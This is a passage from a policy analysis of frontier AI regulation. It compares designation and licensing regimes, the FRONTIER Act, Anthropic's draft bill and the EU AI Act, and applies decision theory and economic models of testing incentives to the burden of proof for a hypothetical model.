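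Except on constitutional grounds, a developer cannot challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary has issued a final one. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington, but filing the case does not lift the order. The court must move quickly and may set the order aside only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Under that standard, the court reviews whether the Secretary reasoned properly from the evidence, so a judge who would have decided differently may still have to uphold the order.

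The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the Secretary bears the burden of justifying an order. This is true at the hearing, but the developer has usually stopped by then, and in court the developer has to show what the Secretary did wrong. The bill is therefore a designation regime until the order arrives, but for the next few weeks its default is closer to that of a licensing regime.

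Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state AI laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting, and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. None of these changes concerns the emergency power, but the new incident reports and audits could give the Secretary better evidence for using it.

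### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October 2026 that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress, after Politico obtained a copy. The draft uses nearly the same measure of harm as the FRONTIER Act. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, which is a narrower set of causes than the FRONTIER Act's. The government apparently could not block a model for helping with a chemical or nuclear weapon unless one of those causes was also involved.

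Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the department would then have to ask a federal district judge in Washington to order a suspension, even if its own officials had found an imminent risk. No other federal agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

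Anthropic told Reuters that the draft reflects the policy framework it published in June, when Dario Amodei also called for legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous releases. The framework (Anthropic, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of significant harm. The draft allows a model to be stopped only if the risk is also imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the draft would regulate Anthropic, the company that wrote it. Anthropic would clearly benefit from making its own models harder to stop, but this does not make its arguments for a judge wrong.

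| | EU AI Act (designation) | FRONTIER Act (emergency order) | Anthropic's draft (suspension) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Imminent catastrophic risk from a listed cause | Foreseeable and imminent risk from a shorter list of causes |
| Evidence | Computing records and the developer's arguments; below the threshold, the Commission's own case | Verifiers' reports, incident reports and the department's own assessment | Evaluators' reports and the department's case |
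| Standard | The developer must substantiate its rebuttal | "Adequate evidence" at the hearing, then deferential court review | No standard of proof in the press accounts |
| Decider | European Commission | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at the department's request |
| Default while the question is open | The model stays available, with extra duties above the threshold | The model proceeds until an order arrives, then stops during the hearing | The model proceeds until the judge orders otherwise |

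### What an imminence test adds to the burden

Under a capability test, the regulator has to show that Larch can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Under an imminence test, the regulator may also have to show that a catastrophe is close. That depends on whether somebody wants to use Larch this way, has the materials and is likely to succeed soon, none of which the regulator can learn by testing the model.

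The difference can be very large. Suppose Larch has the dangerous capability, and leaving it on the market creates a constant 10% chance of a catastrophic attack each year. The chance is about 65% over ten years but about 2.6% over 90 days, the length of a final order under the FRONTIER Act. If the regulator is 80% sure of the capability and thinks Larch poses no such danger without it, the 90-day chance falls to about 2%. A regulator that had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not within that time would fall far short, both at first and at every renewal, even though it was probably right about the capability.

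The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". "Present or impending" describes the risk rather than the harm, so the Secretary could argue that the risk must exist now but the deaths could come much later. The U.S. Supreme Court read "imminent" in roughly this way in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a hazardous waste case. It required a present threat but accepted that people might not feel its effects until later.

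Developers would reply that reading "imminent" to mean "present" makes the word almost meaningless, because nearly every model that poses a catastrophic risk poses it now. They would also point out that the bill uses "catastrophic risk" for ordinary assessments and adds "imminent" only for the power to stop a model, and argue that Congress must therefore have meant something more by it. Both readings are plausible, but the regulator's burden is much heavier under the developers' reading. Which reading applies probably matters more than whether the definition requires 50 or 100 deaths.

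American mine safety law has a more useful definition, which treats a danger as imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before anyone can correct it. Applied to AI, imminence would depend on how long a remedy takes. If Larch's developer can switch off a dangerous feature in an hour, the government can wait for more evidence. If the developer is about to publish the weights, there will be no remedy afterwards, so the danger could be imminent before publication even if an attack is years away.

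Workplace safety law also gives some of these decisions to agencies and others to courts. A mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out at once, but the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which covers most other American workplaces, has to ask a federal court for an order. The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary a power similar to the mine inspector's, while Anthropic's draft is closer to the OSHA arrangement.

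Having a court decide raises the department's burden even when the evidence is the same. Suppose the evidence puts the probability that Larch meets the legal test at 35%. The Secretary might call this adequate evidence, and a reviewing court might uphold the order because the reasoning was sound. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge using the ordinary civil standard would refuse the suspension, because that standard requires a probability above 50%. The department's case would also need to withstand cross-examination by the developer's experts.

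Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours in ordinary civil cases, on less evidence than a final judgment needs. A bill that required regulators to go to court but allowed such orders would keep most of the independence of judicial review while adding little delay.

### Due process, political misuse and acting too late

Supporters of designation argue that fairness requires the government to explain why it is stopping a product that may have cost billions of dollars to develop, and to let the company respond. The FRONTIER Act requires written reasons, access to the evidence and conditions for ending the order. Supporters also argue that developers of safe models would not have to wait in a queue for approval. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says the bill uses outside specialists' expertise and leaves the Commerce Department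 to set criteria for verifiers and to intervene only when a catastrophic risk is imminent.

Recent evidence supports the argument about political misuse. In February and March 2026, President Trump and the Secretary of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. On 26 March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures and wrote that they seemed designed to punish the company, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). The same court, the US District Court for the Northern District of California, later wrote of the administration's justification that "The record is slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

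Judges did not all agree. In April, an appeals panel in Washington declined to pause a Pentagon declaration against Anthropic while the case continued, even though it thought the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. A court can expose a weak case, but a company may lose a lot of business before the court rules.

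This supports requiring a judge to review the evidence before an order is issued, as Anthropic's draft does. Under the FRONTIER Act, an administration with a grudge could keep a new model off the market for up to 45 days before a court examined the evidence. The bill bars federal officials, including the President, from restricting a model by any other route on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but an official could give a different reason. The Pentagon cited the security of its supply chain, and the June export-control order, which the Institute for Law & AI called "a de facto licensing regime", relied on yet another statute. The bill's wording would not necessarily have covered either action.

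The main objection is that a power limited to imminent catastrophe may come too late. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, strongly supports the FRONTIER Act but asked for "a fuller range of tools to act upstream". It wants the government to be able to push companies to close known gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Fathom's support for the bill suggests that its criticism does not come from hostility to designation.

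The bill's timetable supports Fathom's point. A developer must publish its report on a new model by the time it releases the model, so the department might first see some of the results on release day. The verifier's regular reports can be six months apart. A verifier must send an extra report within seven days of determining that new capabilities have invalidated an earlier finding, but it has to notice the capabilities first. If Larch's developer published the weights in the meantime, any order would come too late.

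The Secretary may also suspend training or internal use before a model is released, but only if evidence of an imminent catastrophe exists by then. For Larch it does not, because nobody has run the trial, and the lack of a trial is poor evidence that a catastrophe is imminent. The verifier could say that the safeguards were inadequate, and the Under Secretary could order another assessment, but neither would clearly have the power to delay the release until the trial was done.

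Congress could give the department that power without giving it a general veto. The department could require a developer to run a particular test within 30 days, or to delay publishing the weights until the verifier had seen the result, on a much weaker showing than imminent catastrophe. A mistaken order would delay a developer by a few weeks and make it pay for a test, so there is less reason to demand strong proof than there is for a suspension. The developer might still want a judge to review the orders if officials kept requiring more tests.

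## Decision theory on who should bear the burden when the risk is unknown

Decision theory studies how to choose between options when their outcomes are uncertain. Applying it to a single model such as Larch means comparing two possible mistakes, releasing a dangerous model and restricting a safe one, by how likely each is and how harmful it would be.

### A threshold for known odds

Let *p* again be the probability that Larch is over the danger line. A false clearance costs society *L*. A false halt costs *C*, which includes the research, business and other benefits that people lose while the model is off the market. If the regulator allows Larch, the expected loss is *pL*. If it stops Larch, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. Allowing Larch is better when *pL* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*C*, which gives a simple rule:

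Allow the system only if *p* < *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose a false clearance would be 999 times as bad as a false halt, so *L* = 999*C*. The threshold is then *C* / (1,000*C*), or 1 in 1,000. A regulator that thinks Larch is 99.5% likely to be safe should still stop it, because the 0.5% chance that it is unsafe is five times the threshold.

The formula does not include the burden of proof. If everyone agreed on *p*, a legislature could apply the 1-in-1,000 threshold under either regime, by requiring developers to show a 99.9% probability of safety or by letting the agency designate any system with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous.

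Legislatures tend to pick from a few familiar standards of proof, each of which implies a ratio between *L* and *C*. Requiring developers to prove safety to a 90% standard sets the threshold for *p* at 10%, which is right if a false clearance is nine times as bad as a false halt. If an agency must instead prove danger to the same standard, the threshold rises to 90%, which makes sense only if a false halt is nine times as bad as a false clearance, and hardly anyone believes that about biological weapons. A designation law for catastrophic risks therefore needs an unusually low standard of proof. The "adequate evidence" test in the FRONTIER Act is a step in that direction, while the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not treats the two errors as equally bad.

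### Three hundred trials

The burden of proof matters most when the tests are too small to settle the question. Suppose the law allows Larch to give dangerous biological advice in no more than 1 in 1,000 attempts to obtain it. Testers make 300 independent attempts, and the party with the burden must prove its case with 95% confidence.

The developer must show that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A model with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would complete *n* attempts without a failure with probability 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. This probability is 74% for 300 attempts and falls to 5% only at about 3,000. Even a 300-trial test with no failures would therefore not be enough for the developer to get a licence.

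The regulator must show that the true failure rate is above 1 in 1,000. A single failure is weak evidence, because a model with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would fail at least once in 26% of such tests. It would fail twice or more in only 3.7% of them, so two failures are enough to meet the regulator's burden.

With no failures or one, neither side can meet its burden, and the default decides. This happens very often, even with models well over the line:

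| True failure rate | Chance of no more than one failure in 300 trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000, exactly on the line | 96% |
| 1 in 300, over three times the limit | 74% |
| 1 in 100, ten times the limit | 20% |

The designating agency would miss a model with more than three times the permitted failure rate in about three tests out of four. The licensing authority would stop a model with a tenth of the permitted rate every time. A larger test would help, but the safer model would still have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 attempts. After one failure, the developer would need about 4,700 attempts in total. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and 300 versions of nearly the same question provide much less evidence than 300 different questions.

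A 95% confidence level is also different from *p*. After 300 attempts without a failure, the probability that Larch is over the line depends on what the regulator believed before the test. If the regulator thought every failure rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely, *p* is 74%. If it thought the rate was either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, with equal odds, *p* is about 5%. Two sensible officials could therefore read the same test report and disagree about whether Larch is probably dangerous.

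### When nobody knows the odds

The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) argues that frontier AI may be a harder case, because nobody has yet imagined some of the possible harms.

One response is the worst-case rule, or maximin, under which the regulator picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It would stop Larch whenever a disaster was possible, no matter how unlikely it was or how great the benefits were. Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) argues that this is generally a bad rule for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being. One exception is when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, but then an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits may well lead to the same decision.

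Minimax regret is a less extreme rule that also works without probabilities. Regret is the gap between the result of a decision and the result of the best decision in hindsight. If the regulator allows Larch, its largest possible regret is *L*, and if it stops Larch, its largest possible regret is *C*. The regulator picks the option whose largest possible regret is smaller. Unlike maximin, this rule accounts for the benefits people lose through a false halt.

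*Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator that chooses according to how its decision will look in hindsight, because its critics will judge it that way. In the simplest version, a firm asks for approval of a new product, and the regulator has no reliable evidence about its quality. The truth comes out later whatever the regulator decides, perhaps because another country approved the product. Congress, the press and consumer groups then compare the decision with the best one in hindsight. If the regulator can only say yes or no, it approves everything or nothing, depending on whether its critics punish approving a bad product less or more than rejecting a good one.

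The answer changes if the regulator can approve the product for a share *y* of the market. Its regret is then *yL* if the product is dangerous and (1 − *y*)*C* if it is safe. The regulator minimizes its largest regret by making these equal, which gives *y* = *C* / (*C* + *L*). This is the same fraction as in the threshold rule, but here it is a share of the market. When *L* equals *C*, the regulator opens half the market and cuts its largest regret in half. For catastrophic risks, partial approval is close to a ban. When *L* is 999*C*, the regulator opens a thousandth of the market, and its largest regret falls only from *C* to 0.999*C*.

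Partial approval also works only if the harm shrinks with the market. That assumption is reasonable for self-driving cars, one of Malladi's examples, since fewer cars on the road should mean fewer crashes. But a single terrorist with access to Larch, or a single thief with a copy of its weights, could cause the whole loss. Releasing Larch to a small group might therefore remove most of the benefits but much less of the danger.

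In Malladi's model, *L* and *C* are the penalties that critics impose on the regulator, which may differ from the losses to society. Malladi quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA scientist whose team was ready to recommend a new insulin after four months of review. His supervisor refused to move so fast because, if anything went wrong, people would say the agency had rushed. An AI licensing authority would have the same reason to delay. A designating agency might be too reluctant to act, since a mistaken order against a famous company is immediately public, while a missed danger can stay hidden for years.

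Regulators can also combine pessimistic and optimistic estimates. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) lists several methods, including robust decision making, which looks for options that work acceptably in many different scenarios, and α-maxmin, which gives a weight of α to the worst case and the rest to the best. Suppose experts put *p* for Larch anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10. A regulator that gave the highest estimate a weight of only 1%, and the lowest 99%, would arrive at about 1.1 in 1,000. If *L* is 999*C*, this is above the threshold, so the regulator would stop Larch. Because *L* is so much larger than *C*, the regulator could allow the model only if it gave the highest estimate almost no weight.

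All these methods require some idea of the possible outcomes, and Carpenter notes that medicine took a century or more to build up that knowledge. He also warns of what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst harm so far is the worst that can happen. A regulator with this habit would set *L* too low.

Carpenter therefore wants people to imagine new harms systematically, much as armies do in war games. Regulators should use the results carefully, because if a regulator assigns an infinite loss to one imagined disaster, the threshold falls to zero and it must ban every system that has any chance of causing that disaster. Carpenter adds that anyone who considers the worst scenario should also consider how people would respond to it.

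### When waiting is worth the cost

The threshold rule assumes that the regulator decides once, with the evidence it has, but often it could wait and learn more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the benefit of waiting with the example of a forest that a country can either preserve or turn into farmland. Clearing the forest is irreversible, but preserving it for now leaves both choices open. If research might show that the forest is unusually valuable, the country has an extra reason to wait. This benefit, called the quasi-option value, is the gain in expected value from postponing an irreversible decision until more information arrives.

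Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced the idea in 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy in such cases will generally restrict the activity to some extent.

Publishing Larch's weights is like clearing the forest. Suppose publication would bring benefits worth 100 if Larch is safe and do harm worth 900 if it is dangerous, and that *p* is 5%. The threshold is 100 / (100 + 900), or 10%, so the basic rule favours publication. Now suppose the developer could run the missing novice trial within a year, that the trial would settle whether Larch is dangerous, and that the delay would reduce the benefits from 100 to 80.

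| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50 |
| Wait a year and publish only if Larch is safe | 0.95 × 80 = 76 |
| Never publish | 0 |

Waiting is better by 26, even though *p* is below the original threshold. When a delay would settle the question, the cost of delaying a safe system, *D*, replaces *C* in the formula. The developer should publish now only if *p* is below *D* / (*D* + *L*), which is about 2.2% in this example.

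The result depends on the trial being informative. If it is not, waiting a year and then publishing anyway is worth only 31, because the danger remains and the benefits are smaller. The OECD also notes that delay achieves nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. This is a difficulty for licensing in Larch's case, because outside researchers found one of its problems only after six months of public use, and a longer wait before release might never have revealed it.

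The result also depends on how much of the harm is irreversible. Suppose the developer runs Larch on its own servers, a year of use would reveal any danger, and the regulator could then shut the model down after harm of 100 instead of 900. Releasing Larch immediately is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90, compared with 76 for waiting. The theory therefore supports prior approval more strongly for publishing weights than for running a service that the developer can switch off. This holds only if somebody is monitoring the service and the harm builds up slowly, because switching off a model after a single catastrophic attack would be too late.

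Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD explains that in climate policy, governments cannot recover money spent on cutting emissions, but they also cannot undo the warming that happens while they wait. With AI, patients whom Larch could have helped might die during a year's delay, or a rival with weaker safeguards might take the market. If the loss from delay were 60 instead of 20, waiting would be worth only 38 and the developer should publish. The break-even point is a loss of about 47.

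Economists disagree about how widely the argument for caution applies. The 1974 results cover all-or-nothing choices and cases in which benefits rise in proportion to the amount invested. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000), Gollier, Jullien and Treich instead studied a product that people consume over time while its damage accumulates. People who expect better science can put off sacrifices until they know which ones are necessary, but waiting exposes them to more risk later. In their model, the prospect of better information justifies earlier prevention only if people's "prudence", a measure of how strongly future risk makes them save, is more than twice their aversion to risk.

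Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that real exceptions to the case for caution are probably unimportant in practice. Publishing a model's weights is nearly all-or-nothing, so it fits the 1974 results well. The gradual spread of AI through the economy looks more like a product whose damage accumulates, so the same argument is weaker support for slowing that spread.

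Even when waiting is clearly best for society, companies may not wait voluntarily. Gollier and Treich (2003) explain in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. A developer that delays Larch bears the full loss from the delay, while most of the safety benefit goes to other people.

A legislature can apply the same reasoning to its own choice of regime. Carpenter suggests that AI rules may be easier to reverse than medicines rules, because AI does not yet have the professions and institutions that grew up around drug approval. This favours trying some form of licensing early, since Congress could repeal it if it worked badly. The effects of waiting for proof that licensing is necessary might be harder to reverse, because society could struggle to recover from the most severe harms.

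### The precautionary principle as a rule about burdens

Many environmental laws and treaties include the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, which forbids governments to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A designation regime can satisfy this version by allowing the agency to act on inconclusive evidence.

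The strong version of the precautionary principle is much closer to licensing. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes it as putting the burden of proof on those who create potential risks and requiring regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely.

Sunstein rejects the strong version because "it leads in no direction at all". Every option creates risk, including doing nothing. Suppose Larch could find security flaws in hospital software before criminals do, so that halting it would leave hospitals exposed. If anyone who creates a risk must first prove that it is acceptable, the developer must prove this about the risk of releasing Larch, and the regulator must prove it about the risk of halting Larch. If neither can, the principle forbids both releasing Larch and halting it.

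Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong principle shifts the burden so that firms research the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt. He argues that it does not require eliminating all risk or ignore trade-offs. A licensing law also avoids paralysis in practice, because it puts the burden only on the developer, so nobody has to prove that keeping Larch off the market is safe.

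This answers the charge of paralysis, but supporters still have to explain why the law should treat the risks of releasing Larch differently from the risks of stopping it. They could argue that the harm from release would be larger, more likely or harder to reverse. Those may well be good reasons for frontier AI, but they depend on facts about the technology that the principle alone cannot establish.

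In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle but agrees that it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster, and compares precaution to insurance. Stewart, in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, also rejects the strong principle, but wants regulators to consider society's aversion to large harms and the value of more information before they allow a risky activity.

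Tomasik argues in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* that a heavy burden on either side can lead to extreme conclusions. He prefers to compare expected values, but thinks that doing so also justifies great caution about new and transformative technologies. The threshold formula shows how it can. The formula applies the same rule to both errors, yet a model with a 99.5% chance of being safe would still be stopped if *L* is 999*C*. Supporters and critics of the precautionary principle may therefore agree about a model that could help to start a pandemic. They are more likely to disagree about systems whose worst effects are comparable to the benefits lost by stopping them.

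### Which assumptions favour each regime

In the 300-trial example, licensing stops all the undecided systems and designation allows all of them. If *q* is the share of undecided systems that are dangerous, the loss per undecided system is (1 − *q*)*C* under licensing and *qL* under designation. Licensing is therefore better when *q* is above *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose there are 10,000 undecided systems and *L* is 999*C*. If 100 of them are dangerous, the total loss is 9,900*C* under licensing and 99,900*C* under designation. If only one is dangerous, the loss is 9,999*C* under licensing and 999*C* under designation, about a tenth as much. A very large *L* therefore does not justify licensing by itself. The law's scope also matters a good deal, because dangerous systems are probably much more common among the most capable models than among all chatbots. This supports licensing for a small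 group of models near the danger threshold, with designation as a backstop for the rest.

| | Licensing does better if | Designation does better if |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems among the undecided | They are fairly common | They are very rare |
| Harm from a false clearance | It is sudden or irreversible | It builds up slowly and the agency can stop it |
| Delay | It is cheap and produces evidence | It is costly or produces no evidence |
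| Evidence of danger | Most of it is available before release | Most of it comes from use |

No decision rule can supply the values of *L*, *C* and *p*, so someone still has to estimate them. Suppose stopping Larch would cost $1 billion. If a disaster would also cost $1 billion, the level at which the FRONTIER Act starts to count damage as catastrophic, the threshold is 50%. If it would cost $999 billion, the threshold is 0.1%. The same model could lead to either disaster, and no record of past AI disasters shows which estimate is better.

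The value of *C* is also hard to estimate. The developer can calculate its lost revenue, but that figure leaves out much of the benefit to users, and the developer has a reason to exaggerate it. The loss could be small if customers can switch to a rival model that is nearly as good. Regulators of medicines have better information for this kind of judgement. Chaudhuri and Lo list the burden of disease, the available treatments and patients' preferences among the factors that regulators consider when they balance wrongful approvals against wrongful refusals.

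Estimates of *p* are less reliable, because they depend on tests that may be too small and on starting assumptions that experts dispute. Sunstein (2024), who has worked on such problems for many years, describes the concluding paragraphs of *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

Congress could at least settle how to weigh *L* against *C*, since that is partly a political judgement. Legal Planet advises analysts to follow any guidance on uncertainty in the governing statute, such as a requirement for an adequate margin of safety. An AI law could go further and state how many times worse a false clearance is than a false halt. The agency would then have to estimate only *p*, and a court could check whether it had applied the right threshold.

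## Economic models of what each regime rewards

Estimates of *p* come largely from tests, and the developer usually decides which tests to run. Economists have studied how the burden of proof affects that decision, mostly with medicines, mergers and consumer products in mind.

### A test the developer would rather not run

Suppose releasing Larch would earn its developer 100, and Larch has a 5% chance of being dangerous. A perfect test costs 1, and the law requires the developer to disclose the result. If the developer skips the test and Larch is dangerous, the regulator finds out 20% of the time and stops Larch before it earns anything.

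Under designation, the developer earns 100 from an untested Larch unless Larch is dangerous (a 5% chance) and the regulator catches it (a 20% chance if it is dangerous). The chance of both is 1%, so the developer expects to earn 99. If the developer tests Larch, it pays 1 for the test and loses the whole 100 in the 5% of cases where the result is bad, so it expects 94. It therefore does not test. Under licensing, the developer earns nothing without a test and expects 94 with one, so it tests.

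A more vigilant regulator would not change the developer's decision, because skipping the test would earn 95 even if the regulator caught every dangerous system. A fine for releasing a dangerous, untested system would have to exceed 500 to work, because the developer has only a 1% chance of paying it. A penalty for skipping the test would only have to be just over 5, if the regulator can always tell whether the developer ran it. In this example, a designation law with a duty to test produces the same evidence as a licensing law.

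Licensing creates a problem because the developer wants a test that Larch will pass. Suppose another test also costs 1 but misses half of all dangerous systems. Larch would then reach the market in 97.5% of cases, and the developer's expected payoff would be 96.5. The regulator therefore has to specify which test the developer must use.

The regulator also has to know how many times the developer ran the test. If each run of the weak test gives an independent result and the developer can hide failures, the developer can repeat the test until Larch passes. A dangerous system needs two runs on average to pass, so this costs very little.

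| Regime and test | Developer's expected earnings | Chance that a dangerous Larch stays on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Designation, no test | 99 | 4% |
| Licensing, perfect test | 94 | 0% |
| Licensing, weak test run once | 96.5 | 2.5% |
| Licensing, weak test repeated in secret | 98.95 | 5% |

Licensing does worse than designation if developers can secretly repeat tests and nobody checks the system again after approval. Requiring developers to register each test in advance would help.

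A developer can also improve its chance of winning a wrongful approval by submitting many claims. If it seeks approval for 20 uses that are all unsafe, and each test wrongly passes an unsafe use 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of winning at least one approval. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which here gives 0.25%. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2026) concludes that such a correction suits research whose total cost doesn't depend on the number of hypotheses, and that no correction is needed if costs rise in proportion to that number. Automated question sets for AI are cheap to extend, so they probably need a strong correction. Trials with human novices need a weaker one, because each new trial costs about as much as the last.

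Some testing is hard for any authority to observe. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, studied agencies whose new rules an overseer can veto. The threat of a veto can improve the rules, but the agency puts too much effort into work the overseer can see and too little into the rest. The analogy with AI developers is loose, but they would have a similar reason to polish their results on the listed tests and neglect open-ended searches for other dangers.

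The example also leaves out customers, who may pay more for a tested product. *Regulating New Product Testing* (Collard-Wexler, Grennan and Steck, 2024) models innovation, testing and competition to study how private incentives interact with regulation. Buyers would probably pay for evidence that Larch gives accurate answers, but they have much less reason to pay for evidence that it cannot help a terrorist, since most of the victims would be other people.

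### When to abandon, release and withdraw

Testing usually takes time, and a developer can stop or continue as results come in. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, modelled evidence that builds up gradually before and after release. In their model, a product is either good or bad for society, and everyone sees the same evidence. Testing before release costs money but harms nobody. After release, use of the product provides more evidence at no direct cost, but a bad product does damage in the meantime.

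The best policy has three cutoffs for the probability that the product is good. Suppose that for Larch they are 70%, 85% and 97%. The developer should abandon Larch if the probability falls to 70%, release it if the probability reaches 97%, and keep testing in between. Once Larch is on the market, it should stay there unless the probability falls to 85%.

If Larch is 90% likely to be safe, it should stay on the market if already released, but it should not be newly released, because more tests before release can improve the estimate without exposing anyone. At 80%, releasing Larch would be pointless because it should be withdrawn immediately, but further tests might still be worth paying for.

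An unregulated firm in this model earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so it ignores all three cutoffs, releases its product immediately and never withdraws it. Henry and colleagues compare three ways to change this behavior.

Liability makes the developer pay for the harm its product does. Suppose a safe Larch is worth 100 a year to society, of which the developer earns 50. A dangerous Larch causes society a net loss of 900 a year, after counting the 50 the developer still earns. Under full liability, the developer of a dangerous Larch pays 950 a year in damages and so bears the whole net loss. Because a developer would bear all the loss from a dangerous Larch but receive only half the benefit of a safe one, it gives up on testing too early, releases too late and withdraws too soon.

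Reducing the payment to 500 leaves the developer with half the benefit and half the loss, so it withdraws the system at the right time. But the developer still pays the full cost of testing, so it abandons some promising systems and releases others after too little testing. The best level of liability is therefore below full compensation whenever other people share in the benefits.

A power to order withdrawal is closest to a designation regime. The developer keeps its earnings until the order arrives, so reaching the market is worth more to it than under a liability rule that leads to withdrawal at the same point. It therefore keeps testing weak products for longer and, if testing is cheap, releases products earlier. It always tests products near the withdrawal cutoff, because the regulator would immediately remove any it released there. Designation can therefore encourage testing when a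 system is already under suspicion, but Larch in the first example was not, since it had a 95% chance of being safe.

Authorisation combines approval before release with withdrawal afterwards, but the developer still decides when to stop testing. If the developer captures nearly all the benefits of a good product, it tests too much, spending money on poor products in the hope that lucky results will get them approved. If most of the benefits go to others, it gives up on products too soon.

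Henry and colleagues favor lenient approval when the benefits to others are large. In that case, they would drop liability and set the approval and withdrawal cutoffs below their ideal levels, so that developers have more reason to keep testing. When those benefits are small, they would keep both cutoffs at the ideal levels and use liability to discourage excessive testing.

Frontier AI may well bring large benefits to people who never pay for it, for example through medical research. But a lenient cutoff can still be very demanding when the possible harm is catastrophic. If the ideal cutoff were 99.9%, a lenient authority might accept 99.5%, which few developers could currently show. Henry and colleagues also note that subsidies for testing would reduce the need for leniency. If the government paid for Larch's novice trial, the authority could keep its standard high without discouraging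 the developer from testing.

They find some support for their prediction in aviation, where they consider approval lenient and liability important. One American manufacturer approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft, and the Boeing 737 MAX was certified only 394 days after its first flight. These examples show that regulators are sometimes lenient, but the 737 MAX's two fatal crashes are a reason to doubt that leniency is good policy.

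Henry and colleagues' model also assumes that the regulator is competent, aims at social welfare and can run an approval system for free. Under those assumptions, adding an approval power to a withdrawal power can hardly do harm. They acknowledge that real regulators may lack expertise or serve the industry's interests.

### When later review is worth its cost

The argument for preserving a forest assumed that knowledge would improve while the forest stood. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) studied activities whose effects become known only after somebody undertakes them. A regulator that blocks such an activity learns nothing about its effects.

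Suppose Larch again produces a gain of 100 a year if it is safe and a loss of 900 if it is dangerous, but now the chance of danger is 20%. The first year of use reveals the truth, and Larch would otherwise stay on the market for five more years. The expected result of the first year is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 900, or −100. If Larch is safe, society gains another 500. If it is dangerous, the regulator stops it at a cost of *k*. The total value of allowing it is:

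−100 + 0.8 × 500 − 0.2*k* = 300 − 0.2*k*

Releasing Larch is worthwhile if *k* is below 1,500, even though it is expected to do harm in the first year. More generally, Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that a regulator should block a profitable activity in advance only if its expected effect is negative and undoing it would cost too much. Greater uncertainty about the effects strengthens the case for allowing the activity, because the regulator can let it continue if the effects turn out to be good and stop it if they turn out to be bad.

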